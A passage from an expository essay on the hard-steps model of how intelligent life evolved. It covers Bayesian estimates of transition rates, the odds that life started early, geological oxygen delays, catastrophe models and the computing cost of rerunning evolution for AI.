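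The need for an explanation depends on two uncertain premises, that several steps were hard and that long-lived stars can support intelligence. The explanation also requires civilizations that cross vast distances at enormous speed and never die out or lose interest in expanding. Nobody has seen such a civilization. Hanson and colleagues accept that the model is probably oversimplified, but argue that competition tends to favour whoever expands.

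The choice of reference class is another problem. Treating humanity's date as typical means comparing us with other civilizations at their starting points and leaving out the people who live in grabby civilizations later. If each civilization eventually fills between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, as the model predicts, those later inhabitants could vastly outnumber everyone who lived before the expansion began. If the reference class for the self-sampling assumption (SSA) includes them, a random observer would almost certainly live in an expanded civilization. Our living on a single planet and seeing no other civilizations would then be strong evidence against the model.

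## Estimating transition times from a single history

Carter assumes that the hard steps were slow and uses the time remaining to estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead choose the transitions in advance and use the date of each to estimate how long it should have taken. They conclude that human-like intelligence very probably had only a tiny chance of evolving on Earth, but that conclusion depends largely on what they assumed before looking at the dates.

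### The model

The model keeps Carter's fixed order and constant rates, with β as the expected time for each transition. The case used most below has three transitions: life 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago and human intelligence now. The dates come from fossils, carbon isotopes and molecular clocks, which use genetic differences between lineages to estimate when the lineages separated. The habitable window lasts 5.2 billion years and opened 4.2 billion years ago, so the transitions took 0.4, 2.0 and 1.8 billion years.

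To test a set of expected times, we need its likelihood, which measures how probable it makes the dates we observe. For n transitions that took t₁ to tₙ, the likelihood is

(1/β₁)e^(−t₁/β₁) × … × (1/βₙ)e^(−tₙ/βₙ) ÷ F(L)

F(L) is the chance that all n transitions happen within a window of length L. Dividing by F(L) corrects for a selection effect, because observers evolve only on planets where all n transitions happen in time. Without this correction, the formula would apply to an outsider who picked Earth at random and then watched what happened.

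### Why the dates cannot rule out slow transitions

When every expected time is far longer than the window, each exponential is close to 1, so the numerator is approximately 1/(β₁ × … × βₙ). The hard-steps formula in the previous section gives F(L) ≈ Lⁿ/(n! × β₁ × … × βₙ). The expected times cancel, so the likelihood approaches n!/Lⁿ as they increase.

When the expected times are very short, F(L) is almost 1, so nothing cancels. The likelihood is then very small, because a transition with an expected time of 0.1 Gyr almost never takes 2 Gyr. The table applies the formula to three transitions with the same expected time.

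| Expected time for each transition | Chance of all three within 5.2 Gyr | Likelihood compared with the slow limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Gyr | Almost 100% | 10^−14 |
| 0.5 Gyr | 99.8% | 0.04 |
| 1 Gyr | 89% | 0.39 |
| 2 Gyr | 48% | 0.74 |
| 10 Gyr | 1.6% | 0.97 |
| 100 Gyr | 1 in 44,000 | 1.00 |
| 10^10 Gyr | 1 in 4 × 10^28 | 1.00 |

Earth's dates are strong evidence against the first row and fairly strong evidence against the second. They barely distinguish between the last three, even though their chances of success differ by 26 orders of magnitude. Unequal expected times can fit the dates slightly better. If the expected time for life is about 0.5 Gyr and the other two transitions are extremely slow, the likelihood is still only about 1.9 times the slow limit.

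### What the prior adds

A Bayesian estimate multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible expected times before anyone looks at the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to each factor of ten. For each transition, the prior runs from 10^−14 Gyr to 10^10 Gyr. The lower limit is about five minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium can divide.

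The log-uniform prior is a reasonable way to express ignorance of the order of magnitude, and it is the same whether defined over waiting times or rates. A uniform prior over waiting times up to 10^10 Gyr would put 99 percent of its weight above 10^8 Gyr, while a uniform prior over rates would put nearly all its weight on very fast transitions. But a log-uniform prior still needs bounds, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them introduces an assumption.

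In the three-transition case, the prior puts 27 percent of its weight on rates that give intelligence more than a 1 percent chance of evolving within the window. Updating on Earth's dates reduces this to 0.22 percent. It also reduces the weight on chances above one in 10^12 from 51 to 6 percent, and on chances above one in 10^24 from 84 to 30 percent. The other 70 percent of the final weight is on chances below one in 10^24, low enough that the observable universe would probably contain no other intelligent life.

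The fall from 27 to 0.22 percent makes the dates look more informative than they are. The prior spans 24 factors of ten, 13 of them below 0.1 Gyr. Much of the original 27 percent was therefore on rates that hardly anyone would defend, such as eukaryotes typically evolving within hours. Earth's dates exclude those rates, but they favour three transitions that typically take 10^10 Gyr each over three that typically take 2 Gyr by only 1.3 to 1. The 2 Gyr hypothesis ends up with little weight mainly because the prior has many more factors of ten above 2 Gyr than near it.

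Suppose instead that someone starts with even odds between 2 Gyr for each transition and 10^10 Gyr for each. After seeing the dates, they should still give the faster hypothesis a probability of about 43 percent. On that hypothesis, intelligence evolves on almost half of planets like Earth.

The prior also determines the expected time. After the update, for a slow transition such as the origin of eukaryotes, each factor of ten between about 1 and 10^10 Gyr has almost the same probability. This gives a median of roughly 100,000 Gyr and a mean of roughly 400 million Gyr. Raising the upper bound tenfold would make the mean about nine times longer without any new evidence. The model is therefore not much use for estimating how much faster than average the transition happened on Earth.

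### How low the upper bound would have to be

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculate how far they would have to lower the prior's upper bound to get a more optimistic result. Each entry below is the longest expected time the prior allows for any one transition.

| Transitions | 10% weight on a chance above 1% | 10% weight on a chance above 10% | 50% weight on a chance above 1% | 50% weight on a chance above 10% |
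|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63,000 Gyr | 1,300 Gyr | 63 Gyr | 16 Gyr |
| 3 | 250 Gyr | 40 Gyr | 16 Gyr | 6 Gyr |
| 4 | 63 Gyr | 16 Gyr | 10 Gyr | 4 Gyr |

With three transitions, the upper bound on expected transition times must fall to 40 Gyr before the prior puts even 10 percent of its weight on a chance of success above 10 percent. Setting the bound there means being certain in advance that no transition has an expected time of more than about eight times Earth's window. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such bounds unrealistically low.

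Their argument for much higher bounds is combinatorial, as in the random search for METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. If a transition needs one particular combination of N yes-or-no elements, its rate falls as 2^−N. They compare this to a protein with 300 building blocks, which could fold into more than 10^285 shapes. A random search would take far more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to find the right one, even if every molecule in an ocean of the protein tried a trillion shapes per second. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably, but no such selection happened before life began.

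The argument is strongest for the origin of life, because every later transition happened in populations already under selection. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give reasons why the later transitions might also be slow. It is unclear how the ancestor of the eukaryotes acquired the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, because only eukaryotes have the machinery for engulfing other cells. Language might have needed a particular combination of genetic variants that had no benefit separately, although some researchers think it evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did. These are good reasons to reject an upper bound of 40 Gyr, but they don't justify giving every factor of ten up to 10^10 Gyr the same weight as the range in which gradual evolution would fall.

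Dividing the same history into more transitions also makes the prior more pessimistic, because each transition could independently be slow. Going from two transitions to four lowers the prior probability of a chance above 1 percent from 42 to 18 percent.

Allowing for uncertain dates makes the result less extreme. In a version that includes only the origins of life and eukaryotes, fixed dates leave 4 percent of the weight on a chance above 1 percent. That share rises to 16 percent if life could have taken anywhere from no time to 900 million years to appear, and eukaryotes anywhere from 800 million to 2.8 billion years. It rises because an origin of life that may have been instantaneous no longer rules out the fastest transitions in the prior.

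### What would change the result

A second independent instance of a transition would be much better evidence than an earlier fossil. If the second instance could have occurred at any time in a period τ, the likelihood is multiplied by 1 − e^(−τ/β), the chance of at least one more success in that period when the expected time is β. If τ is 4 Gyr, this factor is 0.86 for an expected time of 2 Gyr and 0.000004 for an expected time of a million Gyr. The likelihood now falls towards zero as β grows, so extremely slow rates are incompatible with the data. For the same reason, the many separate origins of multicellular life rule out an extremely slow rate for that transition.

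An earlier date has to be extremely early to have a similar effect. Fossil eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would still be compatible with an expected transition time of more than 1,000 billion years. Signs of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to conclude that the origin of life is not extremely rare. Finding that Earth will stay habitable for far longer than climate models predict would also be enough, because the transitions would then have happened early in the habitable window.

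The result also reverses under the self-indication assumption (SIA). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply SIA by weighting each set of expected times by its chance of producing intelligence, F(L). This cancels the division by F(L) that corrected for selection, so the mathematics is the same as if we had ignored the selection effect. In the three-transition case, expected times of 2 Gyr each are then favored over expected times of 100 Gyr each by about 16,000 to 1.

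Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this version because SIA favours almost any theory with enough observers, a problem that the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment illustrates. Their main result depends on rejecting SIA, and further fossil dating cannot settle whether they are right to do so.

*A Lonely Universe*, a review in Inference, objects to the choice of transitions. Eukaryotes, sex and human-like intelligence evolved only in our own lineage, so the reviewer sees no reason to expect them on other planets. On this view, using our dates to predict when intelligence will evolve elsewhere is like using the history of English to predict when the Great Vowel Shift will happen there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly answer this objection. If intelligence had a much easier route, most observers should have arrived by it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. This makes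 far easier routes unlikely, but it doesn't rule out many equally hard ones.

Inference also compares Earth to a crow that has been solving puzzles for 40 minutes of a 50-minute test, and concludes that the puzzles it solved quickly were easy. This leaves out the selection effect. If we heard only from crows that solved every puzzle in time, a quick solution to the first puzzle would be much weaker evidence that it was easy.

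### Did life start quickly because it starts easily?

A quick start seems most informative for the first transition, the origin of life. In 2002 Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95 percent confidence that life has more than a 13 percent chance of starting on a planet like Earth. In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) found life's early date far from conclusive and still compatible with life having started only once in the history of the universe.

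Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculate a limit on how strongly life's early start on Earth supports the view that life starts easily. They assume that intelligence needs some minimum time to evolve after life begins, so observers can only live on planets where life began before a cut-off. Life on Earth began within a period Δt₁, and the full period up to the cut-off is Δt₂. If life starts very easily, it is almost certain to appear within Δt₁. If it starts with great difficulty, then on planets with observers it is equally likely to appear at any moment up to the cut-off, so the chance that it appears within Δt₁ is Δt₁/Δt₂. The evidence therefore favours an easy start by a factor of at most Δt₂/Δt₁.

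The factor is 15 when Δt₁ is 0.2 Gyr and Δt₂ is 3 Gyr, but only 1.1 with more cautious values of 0.8 and 0.9 Gyr. Spiegel and Turner then try three priors. Two of them, one uniform over rates and the other uniform over waiting times, barely change after the update. They think Lineweaver and Davis in effect used the prior over rates. The third prior is log-uniform from 0.001 to 1,000 origins of life per Gyr, and with the optimistic dates it leaves about a 12 percent chance that the rate is below one per Gyr. Extending this prior down to 10^−22 per Gyr, roughly one origin in the observable universe, would raise that chance to about 40 percent.

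In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) agree that the prior has the strongest influence when the only evidence is that life appeared at least once on Earth. They add that a large number of habitable worlds does not by itself make life likely to be common.

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) drops the fixed minimum time and treats the later evolution of intelligence as a second transition with its own unknown rate. He then compares only a very fast and a very slow origin of life, so the odds don't depend on how the prior spreads its weight between these extremes. If both transitions are slow, their dates are effectively two random points in a window of length T. When t is much smaller than T, the earlier one falls within an initial period of length t with a probability of about 2t/T. If life starts fast, it is certain to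 begin within that period. The odds in favour of a fast start are therefore about T/(2t), and they depend heavily on which evidence of early life we accept.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age | Odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Australian microfossils | 3.47 Gyr | 2.8 to 1 |
| Greenland stromatolites (layered microbial structures) | 3.7 Gyr | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in zircon crystals, disputed | 4.1 Gyr | 8.7 to 1 |
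| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 Gyr | 13 to 1 |

The last row comes from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping 2025), which uses a molecular-clock date for the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the population from which all known life descends. The odds in favour of rapid abiogenesis are above 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for strong evidence, and rise to about 15 to 1 if Earth stays habitable for another 1.8 Gyr. If life began on Mars and travelled here, the odds are at least 9 to 1.

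Kipping cautions that the estimate of LUCA's date is recent and may not hold up. Its 95 percent interval extends as late as 4.09 billion years ago, which would give odds of about 8 to 1 for a fast start. The date is still better evidence than Whitmire's argument from our existence, because observers could have found a later one. The odds also have to be combined with a prior. Someone who thought a slow start a thousand times as likely as a fast one before seeing this evidence should still think it about 77 times as likely afterward.

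Kipping calls these the minimum odds, because they rise if intelligence evolves faster than he assumes. But his model has only one transition after the origin of life. Further hard steps weaken the evidence from an early start, as in Hanson's calculation with six hard steps. With five hard steps after the origin of life, the LUCA date gives odds of only about 5 to 1.

### After a quick start

Even if life starts quickly, the later transitions can be slow. The chemistry that produced the first cells has little to do with how a cell acquires a mitochondrion or how an ape acquires language, so the model gives each transition its own rate. A quick start leaves only a few hundred million more years for the rest. Suppose each of the three transitions in the main case has an expected time of 100 Gyr. All three then occur within the window on about one planet in 44,000. If life starts at once and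 the other two still have expected times of 100 Gyr, both occur within the window on about one planet in 770. If life starts at once but the other two have expected times of a million Gyr each, the chance is about one in 70 billion.

Kipping's 2020 analysis also separates the two questions, favouring a quick restart of life if Earth's history were rerun but giving odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely follow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are far more pessimistic, mostly because of their prior. Kipping objects to log-uniform priors because their bounds influence the answer, and instead uses a standard prior for the share of reruns that succeed. For each transition, that prior puts only about 6 percent of its weight on a share below 1 percent, and less than a millionth on a share below one in 10^12. The prior of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues puts 73 percent of its weight on a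 chance below 1 percent of completing all three of their transitions, and 49 percent on a chance below one in 10^12. Kipping's prior so nearly excludes extremely rare transitions that his analysis would not find them from Earth's dates.

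## Geological evidence: waiting for the planet, catastrophes and dead ends

The timing models assume that conditions on Earth allowed each transition as soon as the previous one was complete. If eukaryotes needed oxygen that the atmosphere didn't yet contain, part of the two-billion-year gap before they appeared reflects the slow build-up of oxygen rather than how improbable they were.

The geobiologist Daniel Mills and his colleagues Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright develop this idea in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). Carter had dismissed the possibility that intelligence usually evolves quickly, because he could think of no particular reason for humans to arrive so late. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can suggest several. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans evolved late because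 Earth became suitable for them late. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

### What five steps may have waited for

Mills and colleagues took the five most popular candidates from eight published lists of hard steps. They concede that these fit Carter's model fairly well. The oldest firm evidence for each step comes on average 0.84 billion years after that for the previous step, and the longest gaps are only two to three times the shortest. But each step may also have needed conditions that the young Earth lacked. The table gives oxygen as a share of today's level.

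| Candidate step | What it may have waited for | When Earth met the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilising impacts | Between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Seas below about 70°C, or enough land and fresh water | Disputed |
| Eukaryotes | 0.001 to 0.4% of today's oxygen | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% | Disputed, but probably not before the first rise in oxygen |
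| Humans | 53 to 59% | About 420 to 400 million years ago |

The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until the Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when about half of Earth's history had passed. Oxygen then stayed well below today's level, usually at an estimated 1 to 10 percent of it, and came close to it only about 400 million years ago. The minimum oxygen level for humans is based on the highest places where people live permanently. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88 percent of today's level, so an industrial civilization could not have started much earlier either.

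On this account, human-like intelligence took about 400 million years to evolve, rather than 4.5 billion, once the air could support it. Mills and colleagues note that such a limit explains why a transition did not happen sooner, but not how or why it happened.

The evidence that evolution had to wait for the planet is weakest for animals and photosynthesis. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. Low oxygen might still have kept them from growing large. In an experiment with snowflake yeast, clusters grew much larger with no oxygen or with 72 percent of today's level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 percent. But the yeast may be a poor guide, because the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had whip-like flagella that could move water past their cells. For photosynthesis, some chemical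 evidence suggests early seas were above 70°C, too hot for the bacteria that release oxygen. Many climate modellers estimate they were below 40°C, in which case heat was not the obstacle.

### Why a transition might happen only once

Biologists usually assume that a transition that happened only once was improbable. Mills and colleagues describe other explanations for a single case.

Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared innovations that seem unique with ones that evolved repeatedly, and found that the seemingly unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old. We would expect this if time erases the evidence of repeats. The ancestors of algae and plants took in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, which looked like a unique event until biologists realised that the ancestor of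 an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised it as a second case.

The first success may also prevent later ones by filling the niche. Bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, using different pigments. One analysis suggests that the two types can coexist because each does well where the other does badly, but that together they leave no room for a third. The first success may also prevent later ones by changing the environment. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and its descendants then added so much that life could not easily begin again.

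Similar explanations exist for all five candidates:

- Life could have started ten or more times, with only one lineage surviving.
- The first bacteria to release oxygen could have outcompeted later ones before those had perfected the chemistry.
- Some fossils that look like early eukaryotes could come from separate mergers of simpler cells. However, two biologists who also proposed several such mergers called the idea that modern eukaryotes drove the others to extinction "ecologically naive".
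- At least four other groups evolved complex multicellular bodies. Only animals did so with cells that can swallow other cells, perhaps because they filled that niche first.
- Humans may have displaced other hominins that were close to the same abilities.

These arguments make uniqueness weak evidence that a transition was improbable, but they are not evidence that it was easy. If the first success always prevents a second, we would find exactly one origin whether the transition usually takes ten million years or ten trillion.

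### How long planets take to gain oxygen

If Earth's chemistry set the pace of evolution, intelligence can be common only if other planets' chemistry usually changes at a similar pace or faster. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis evolved, the Great Oxidation would eventually follow, although estimates of the delay range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years. Some models of Earth's chemistry also produce the later rise of oxygen to modern levels without a special trigger.

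Other planets might gain oxygen faster, more slowly or never, depending on their mass, composition and orbit. Nobody knows whether Earth was fast, typical or slow. If oxygen usually takes longer to build up than a planet stays habitable, most planets fail to produce intelligent life for geological reasons. Mills and colleagues accept that a version of the hard-steps model would then still hold, with geological events as the hard steps. The observation selection effect applies to these steps too, since people can only live on a planet that gained oxygen in time.

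In *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (2025), Horne and colleagues find that the earlier photosynthesis evolves, the longer oxygen takes to accumulate afterward. This is because the early ocean traps phosphorus, an essential nutrient, which limits photosynthesis. A planet where photosynthesis evolves a billion years earlier than on Earth might therefore gain oxygen much less than a billion years earlier.

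### Responses to Mills and colleagues

Hanson accepts that each step might have had to wait for the right conditions. His main new objection is that the universe appears empty. If no step so far was hard, something else must stop almost every planet from producing a civilization that visibly expands across space. Early accidents could do this by leaving most planets permanently stuck, but Mills and colleagues expect signs of technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson argues that the obstacle must then lie between our stage and visible expansion, a possibility they don't explore. They do point out that astronomers have searched very little of the sky for signals. This makes the lack of detected signals unsurprising, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of visibly altered galaxies.

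Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines hard steps with geological delays. He estimates that about half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation, because gases and minerals at Earth's surface used up the early oxygen. More than a billion years then passed between the first eukaryotes and large animals. Once he adds such delays, only two or three hard steps fit Earth's history.

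Watson's best candidate is photosynthesis that releases oxygen. It needs two light-capturing systems working together and a unique catalyst to split water. Every plant and alga acquired it from the same group of bacteria. Eukaryotes are his other main candidate, although he admits they appeared fairly soon after the Great Oxidation and might have been almost inevitable by then.

On one account he considers, life caused some of the later delay. Algae and fungi spread onto land and sped up the weathering of rock, which removed carbon dioxide from the air and brought on severe ice ages. These may have split life into small, isolated populations. In such populations, cells that gave up their own reproduction for the good of a larger body would have been safer from cheats that kept reproducing.

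Other reactions have been cautious. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025) quotes the physicist Paul Davies as calling the case "far from proven either way", while the astrobiologist Michael Wong sympathises with the reasoning but sees no "slam-dunk case". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) mentions the theory as an alternative without hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says the criticism has reduced the impact of the grabby-civilizations model. That seems too strong, because Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the assumption the model depends on.

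### Adding oxygen to the Bayesian model

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested the effect of an oxygen delay in 2021. In their most extreme version, vertebrates can't colonise the land until oxygen is high enough, which happens 800 million years ago, and intelligence can't evolve until vertebrates are on land, which happens 340 million years ago. The two transitions then take only 460 and 340 million years. This shifts the estimates towards faster rates, but more than 60 percent of the final weight is still on rates that give intelligence less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving.

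Oxygen makes so little difference because the selection effect still applies after it rises. If Earth has another billion years, the two transitions took 0.8 billion of the 1.8 billion years available. By the likelihood formula in the previous section, an expected time of 0.5 Gyr for each transition fits these dates only about 1.5 times as well as an extremely long one. The rest of the pessimism comes from the prior. With only these two transitions and each expected time capped at 10^10 Gyr, a rough calculation puts closer to a quarter of the weight below one in 10^12, so the published figure seems to require a wider prior or more transitions.

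Better dates for the rise in oxygen are unlikely to rule out the very slow rates. If human-like intelligence was the only transition that had to wait for modern oxygen levels, it appeared 0.4 billion years into a 1.4-billion-year window. That timing favours an easy transition over an extremely hard one by at most 1.4/0.4, or 3.5 to 1. For odds of 100 to 1, humans would have had to appear within 14 million years of the window opening. Even if Earth stayed habitable for the Sun's remaining 5 billion years, the odds would reach only 13.5 to 1.

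Other evidence could count more strongly against extremely slow rates, such as an independent second case of a transition or a detailed biological explanation that didn't need extraordinary luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that the origins of life and eukaryotes will turn out to have no such explanation, and they accept that finding easy routes would prove this prediction wrong. Adopting the self-indication assumption would also rule out the slow rates, without any new evidence.

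### Why hard steps can happen fast

The limit of 3.5 to 1 assumes that a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in its window. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) show that this assumption fails if life can lose its progress, in which case the timing favours an easy step even less.

Suppose a transition happens at a rate λ, while catastrophes that undo earlier progress happen at a rate μ. The transition comes first with probability λ/(λ + μ), and when it does, it takes 1/(λ + μ) on average. If catastrophes are far more frequent than the transition, this average is close to 1/μ, so the wait depends almost entirely on the rate of catastrophes and not on how hard the transition was.

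One of their figures shows when each step happens on planets that complete six hard steps. The expected time for each step is 1,000 times the habitable window. A catastrophe can wipe out the first two steps and return the planet to its starting state, but it can't undo the other four. The three panels in the figure's top row show this model with averages of 5, 20 and 100 catastrophes per window:

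- With 5, the first three steps come slightly sooner than they would without catastrophes.
- With 20, they start to bunch together.
- With 100, they come almost back to back, and the whole history looks like one with only four hard steps, evenly spaced.

In a window of 5.5 billion years, 100 catastrophes come to one every 55 million years on average. On successful planets, the second step therefore takes about 55 million years, although its expected time is 5.5 trillion years. The step is no easier with catastrophes, but on planets where it would have taken longer, a catastrophe usually undid the first step before the second could happen.

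The three panels in the bottom row show a model in which more complex life is more fragile. The last step faces the full rate of catastrophe, the one before it a third of that rate, and the one before that a ninth. On successful planets, the steps get shorter towards the end. At the highest catastrophe rate in the figure, the last two take roughly 165 and 55 million years.

Earth's history has a similar pattern. Diverse animals appeared about 550 million years ago, land vertebrates about 350 million years ago, much larger brains within the past 10 million years and language within the past million. Carter's model allows only one or two hard steps in such a short period, but the catastrophe model allows more. The fossil record doesn't have to contain the catastrophes, because the risk alone makes histories with quick steps more likely to survive.

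A dead end has much the same effect. If life usually gets permanently stuck within 55 million years unless it makes some transition first, life on every successful planet will have made that transition quickly. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest the genetic code as a possible example. Simpler codes might have formed more easily from the available chemicals but limited how complex life could become. If one of them had become established first, it might have prevented ours from evolving.

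Kipping's odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of an easy origin of life assume that, if life were slow to start, it could have started at any time before the window closed. If life instead had to start before a dead end or a run of catastrophes prevented it, an early start would be much weaker evidence that life starts easily. The same applies to the 400 million years between the arrival of modern oxygen levels and the arrival of humans, which Mills and colleagues regard as quick.

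The model shows what would happen if catastrophes or dead ends were common. We don't know whether they were severe or frequent enough to have this effect, so the model doesn't show that fast transitions are usually hard. It also requires even more luck than Carter's model. In the top-row panel with 100 catastrophes, a planet that has completed the first step has about a one in 100,000 chance of completing the second before the next catastrophe.

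### Could catastrophes replace hard steps?

Another theory, neocatastrophism, holds that intelligence evolves easily but catastrophes have delayed it. On this view, events such as gamma-ray bursts kept resetting life across the galaxy, and intelligence is only now appearing on many planets because the bursts have become rarer.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall test a version with five easy transitions, each expected to take a tenth of the habitable window. Without catastrophes, about 97 percent of planets would complete all five within that window. With catastrophes that become rarer over time, intelligence arrives late, but any transition the catastrophes can't undo still happens early. Gamma-ray bursts mainly affect life on land and in shallow water, so they don't explain why eukaryotes took more than a billion years to evolve in the sea.

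Arrival times also vary widely in this version, so some civilizations should be hundreds of millions of years older than ours. If repeated disasters had held intelligence back on Earth, we might expect fossils showing that catastrophes repeatedly wiped out land animals or lineages with growing brains. Instead, vertebrates first reached land about 340 million years ago, and animals have been large enough to carry human-sized brains for hundreds of millions of years.

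### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts. A second Earth here means a planet that starts with the same geology and the same Sun.

| | No hard steps, slow planet | Hard steps with geological delays | Hard steps with catastrophes or dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time on planets like Earth | About 4 to 5 Gyr | Far longer than the habitable window | Longer still, and infinite if some dead ends are permanent |
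| A second Earth | Probably produces intelligence at a similar date | Probably never gets beyond microbes | Probably keeps starting over or gets stuck |
| A planet that gained oxygen a billion years earlier | Intelligence probably comes about a billion years earlier | The chance of intelligence is higher but still small | More time helps if life can start over, but not if it is stuck |

If Mills and colleagues are right, whether intelligence was slow to evolve on Earth depends on how quickly other planets gain oxygen. If most need only two billion years to reach modern levels, Earth's 4.5 billion years was slow, even though nothing went wrong in Earth's biology.

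If hard steps remain after oxygen rises, an earlier rise would not make intelligence appear sooner on a typical planet. If two such steps remain and the time available for them increases from 2 to 3 billion years, the chance of completing both rises by a factor of (3/2)^2, or 2.25, under Carter's formula. A chance of one in a million would become about one in 440,000.

The most direct test is to measure the air of Earth-like planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues expect to find all three stages of Earth's atmosphere, with little oxygen on young planets, more on older ones and modern levels on the oldest. Watson expects astronomers to find planets with life like that of the early Earth, but probably none with oxygen-rich air. If life is also unlikely to begin, signs of any life should be rare. If astronomers examined twenty old planets with life and found oxygen on none of them,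 they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in seven such planets gains it. That result would not show whether biology or geology had kept oxygen from building up.

*Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes newly reported Australian microfossils that may be eukaryotes hundreds of millions of years older than earlier finds. If they are, eukaryotes followed the Great Oxidation more closely than earlier finds suggested, as Mills and colleagues would expect, but then took even longer to produce animals. Better measurements of ancient oxygen could show whether a lack of it delayed animals during that time. Proof that the fossils came from a separate merger of cells would be stronger evidence, because it would be a second case of the transition.

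Catastrophes and dead ends are harder to test, since the histories that failed left no observers. Laboratory work on alternative genetic codes could at least show whether some form more easily than ours and evolve more slowly afterwards. None of these tests covers the step from clever animals to humans, and neither would finding oxygen in another planet's air. Signs of technology on several planets would test that step, and Mills and colleagues expect such signs to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

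## The computing cost of repeating evolution

Years are a poor measure of how hard a digital system has to work to produce human-like intelligence. A computer twice as fast halves the years without changing anything about the evolution it simulates. The amount of computation is a better measure, and is roughly

population × generations × computation needed to test one organism

The time evolution takes would matter again if the organisms had robot bodies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that robots act in real time, so repeating the important steps with them might take millions of years.

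The number of organisms can also be a misleading guide to how much computing is needed. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes are alive today, so the lower figure is too small if it includes them, but they have no brains. By comparison, there are about 10^19 insects, and before farming there were fewer than 10^7 humans. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of organisms, because testing an organism for intelligence probably means simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks.

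### Two arguments from evolution to machine intelligence

Interest in this cost comes mainly from people who take human evolution as evidence that engineers can build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this from 1976 onwards. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, people can probably produce it too before long.

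Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this reasoning. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution produced intelligence without foresight, which shows that designs for intelligence are not extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by their own methods. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could produce intelligence by rerunning evolution on fast enough computers.

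The argument from problem difficulty needs an independent reason to trust engineers. Anyone who trusts engineers to solve problems that evolution could solve only by extreme luck doesn't need the evidence from evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computing is needed to repeat evolution, which we can try to estimate. Both arguments assume that human intelligence did not take extraordinary luck to evolve. Flight evolved several times and human-like intelligence only once, so Moravec's comparison with flight fits the intelligence of crows and octopuses better than that of humans.

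### The 2012 estimate

Shulman and Bostrom start with 10^19 insects and give each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. The figure per insect is deliberately high, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They multiply the total by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. They then compress a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, so the simulation must run a billion times faster than real evolution.

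The remaining input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on the level of detail. The table shows the result of multiplying this by the other inputs.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOPS | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
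| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOPS | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOPS | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOPS | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small, since it would require that simulating a neuron takes 0.001 FLOPS. They may have twice applied the thousandfold reduction from grouping neurons.

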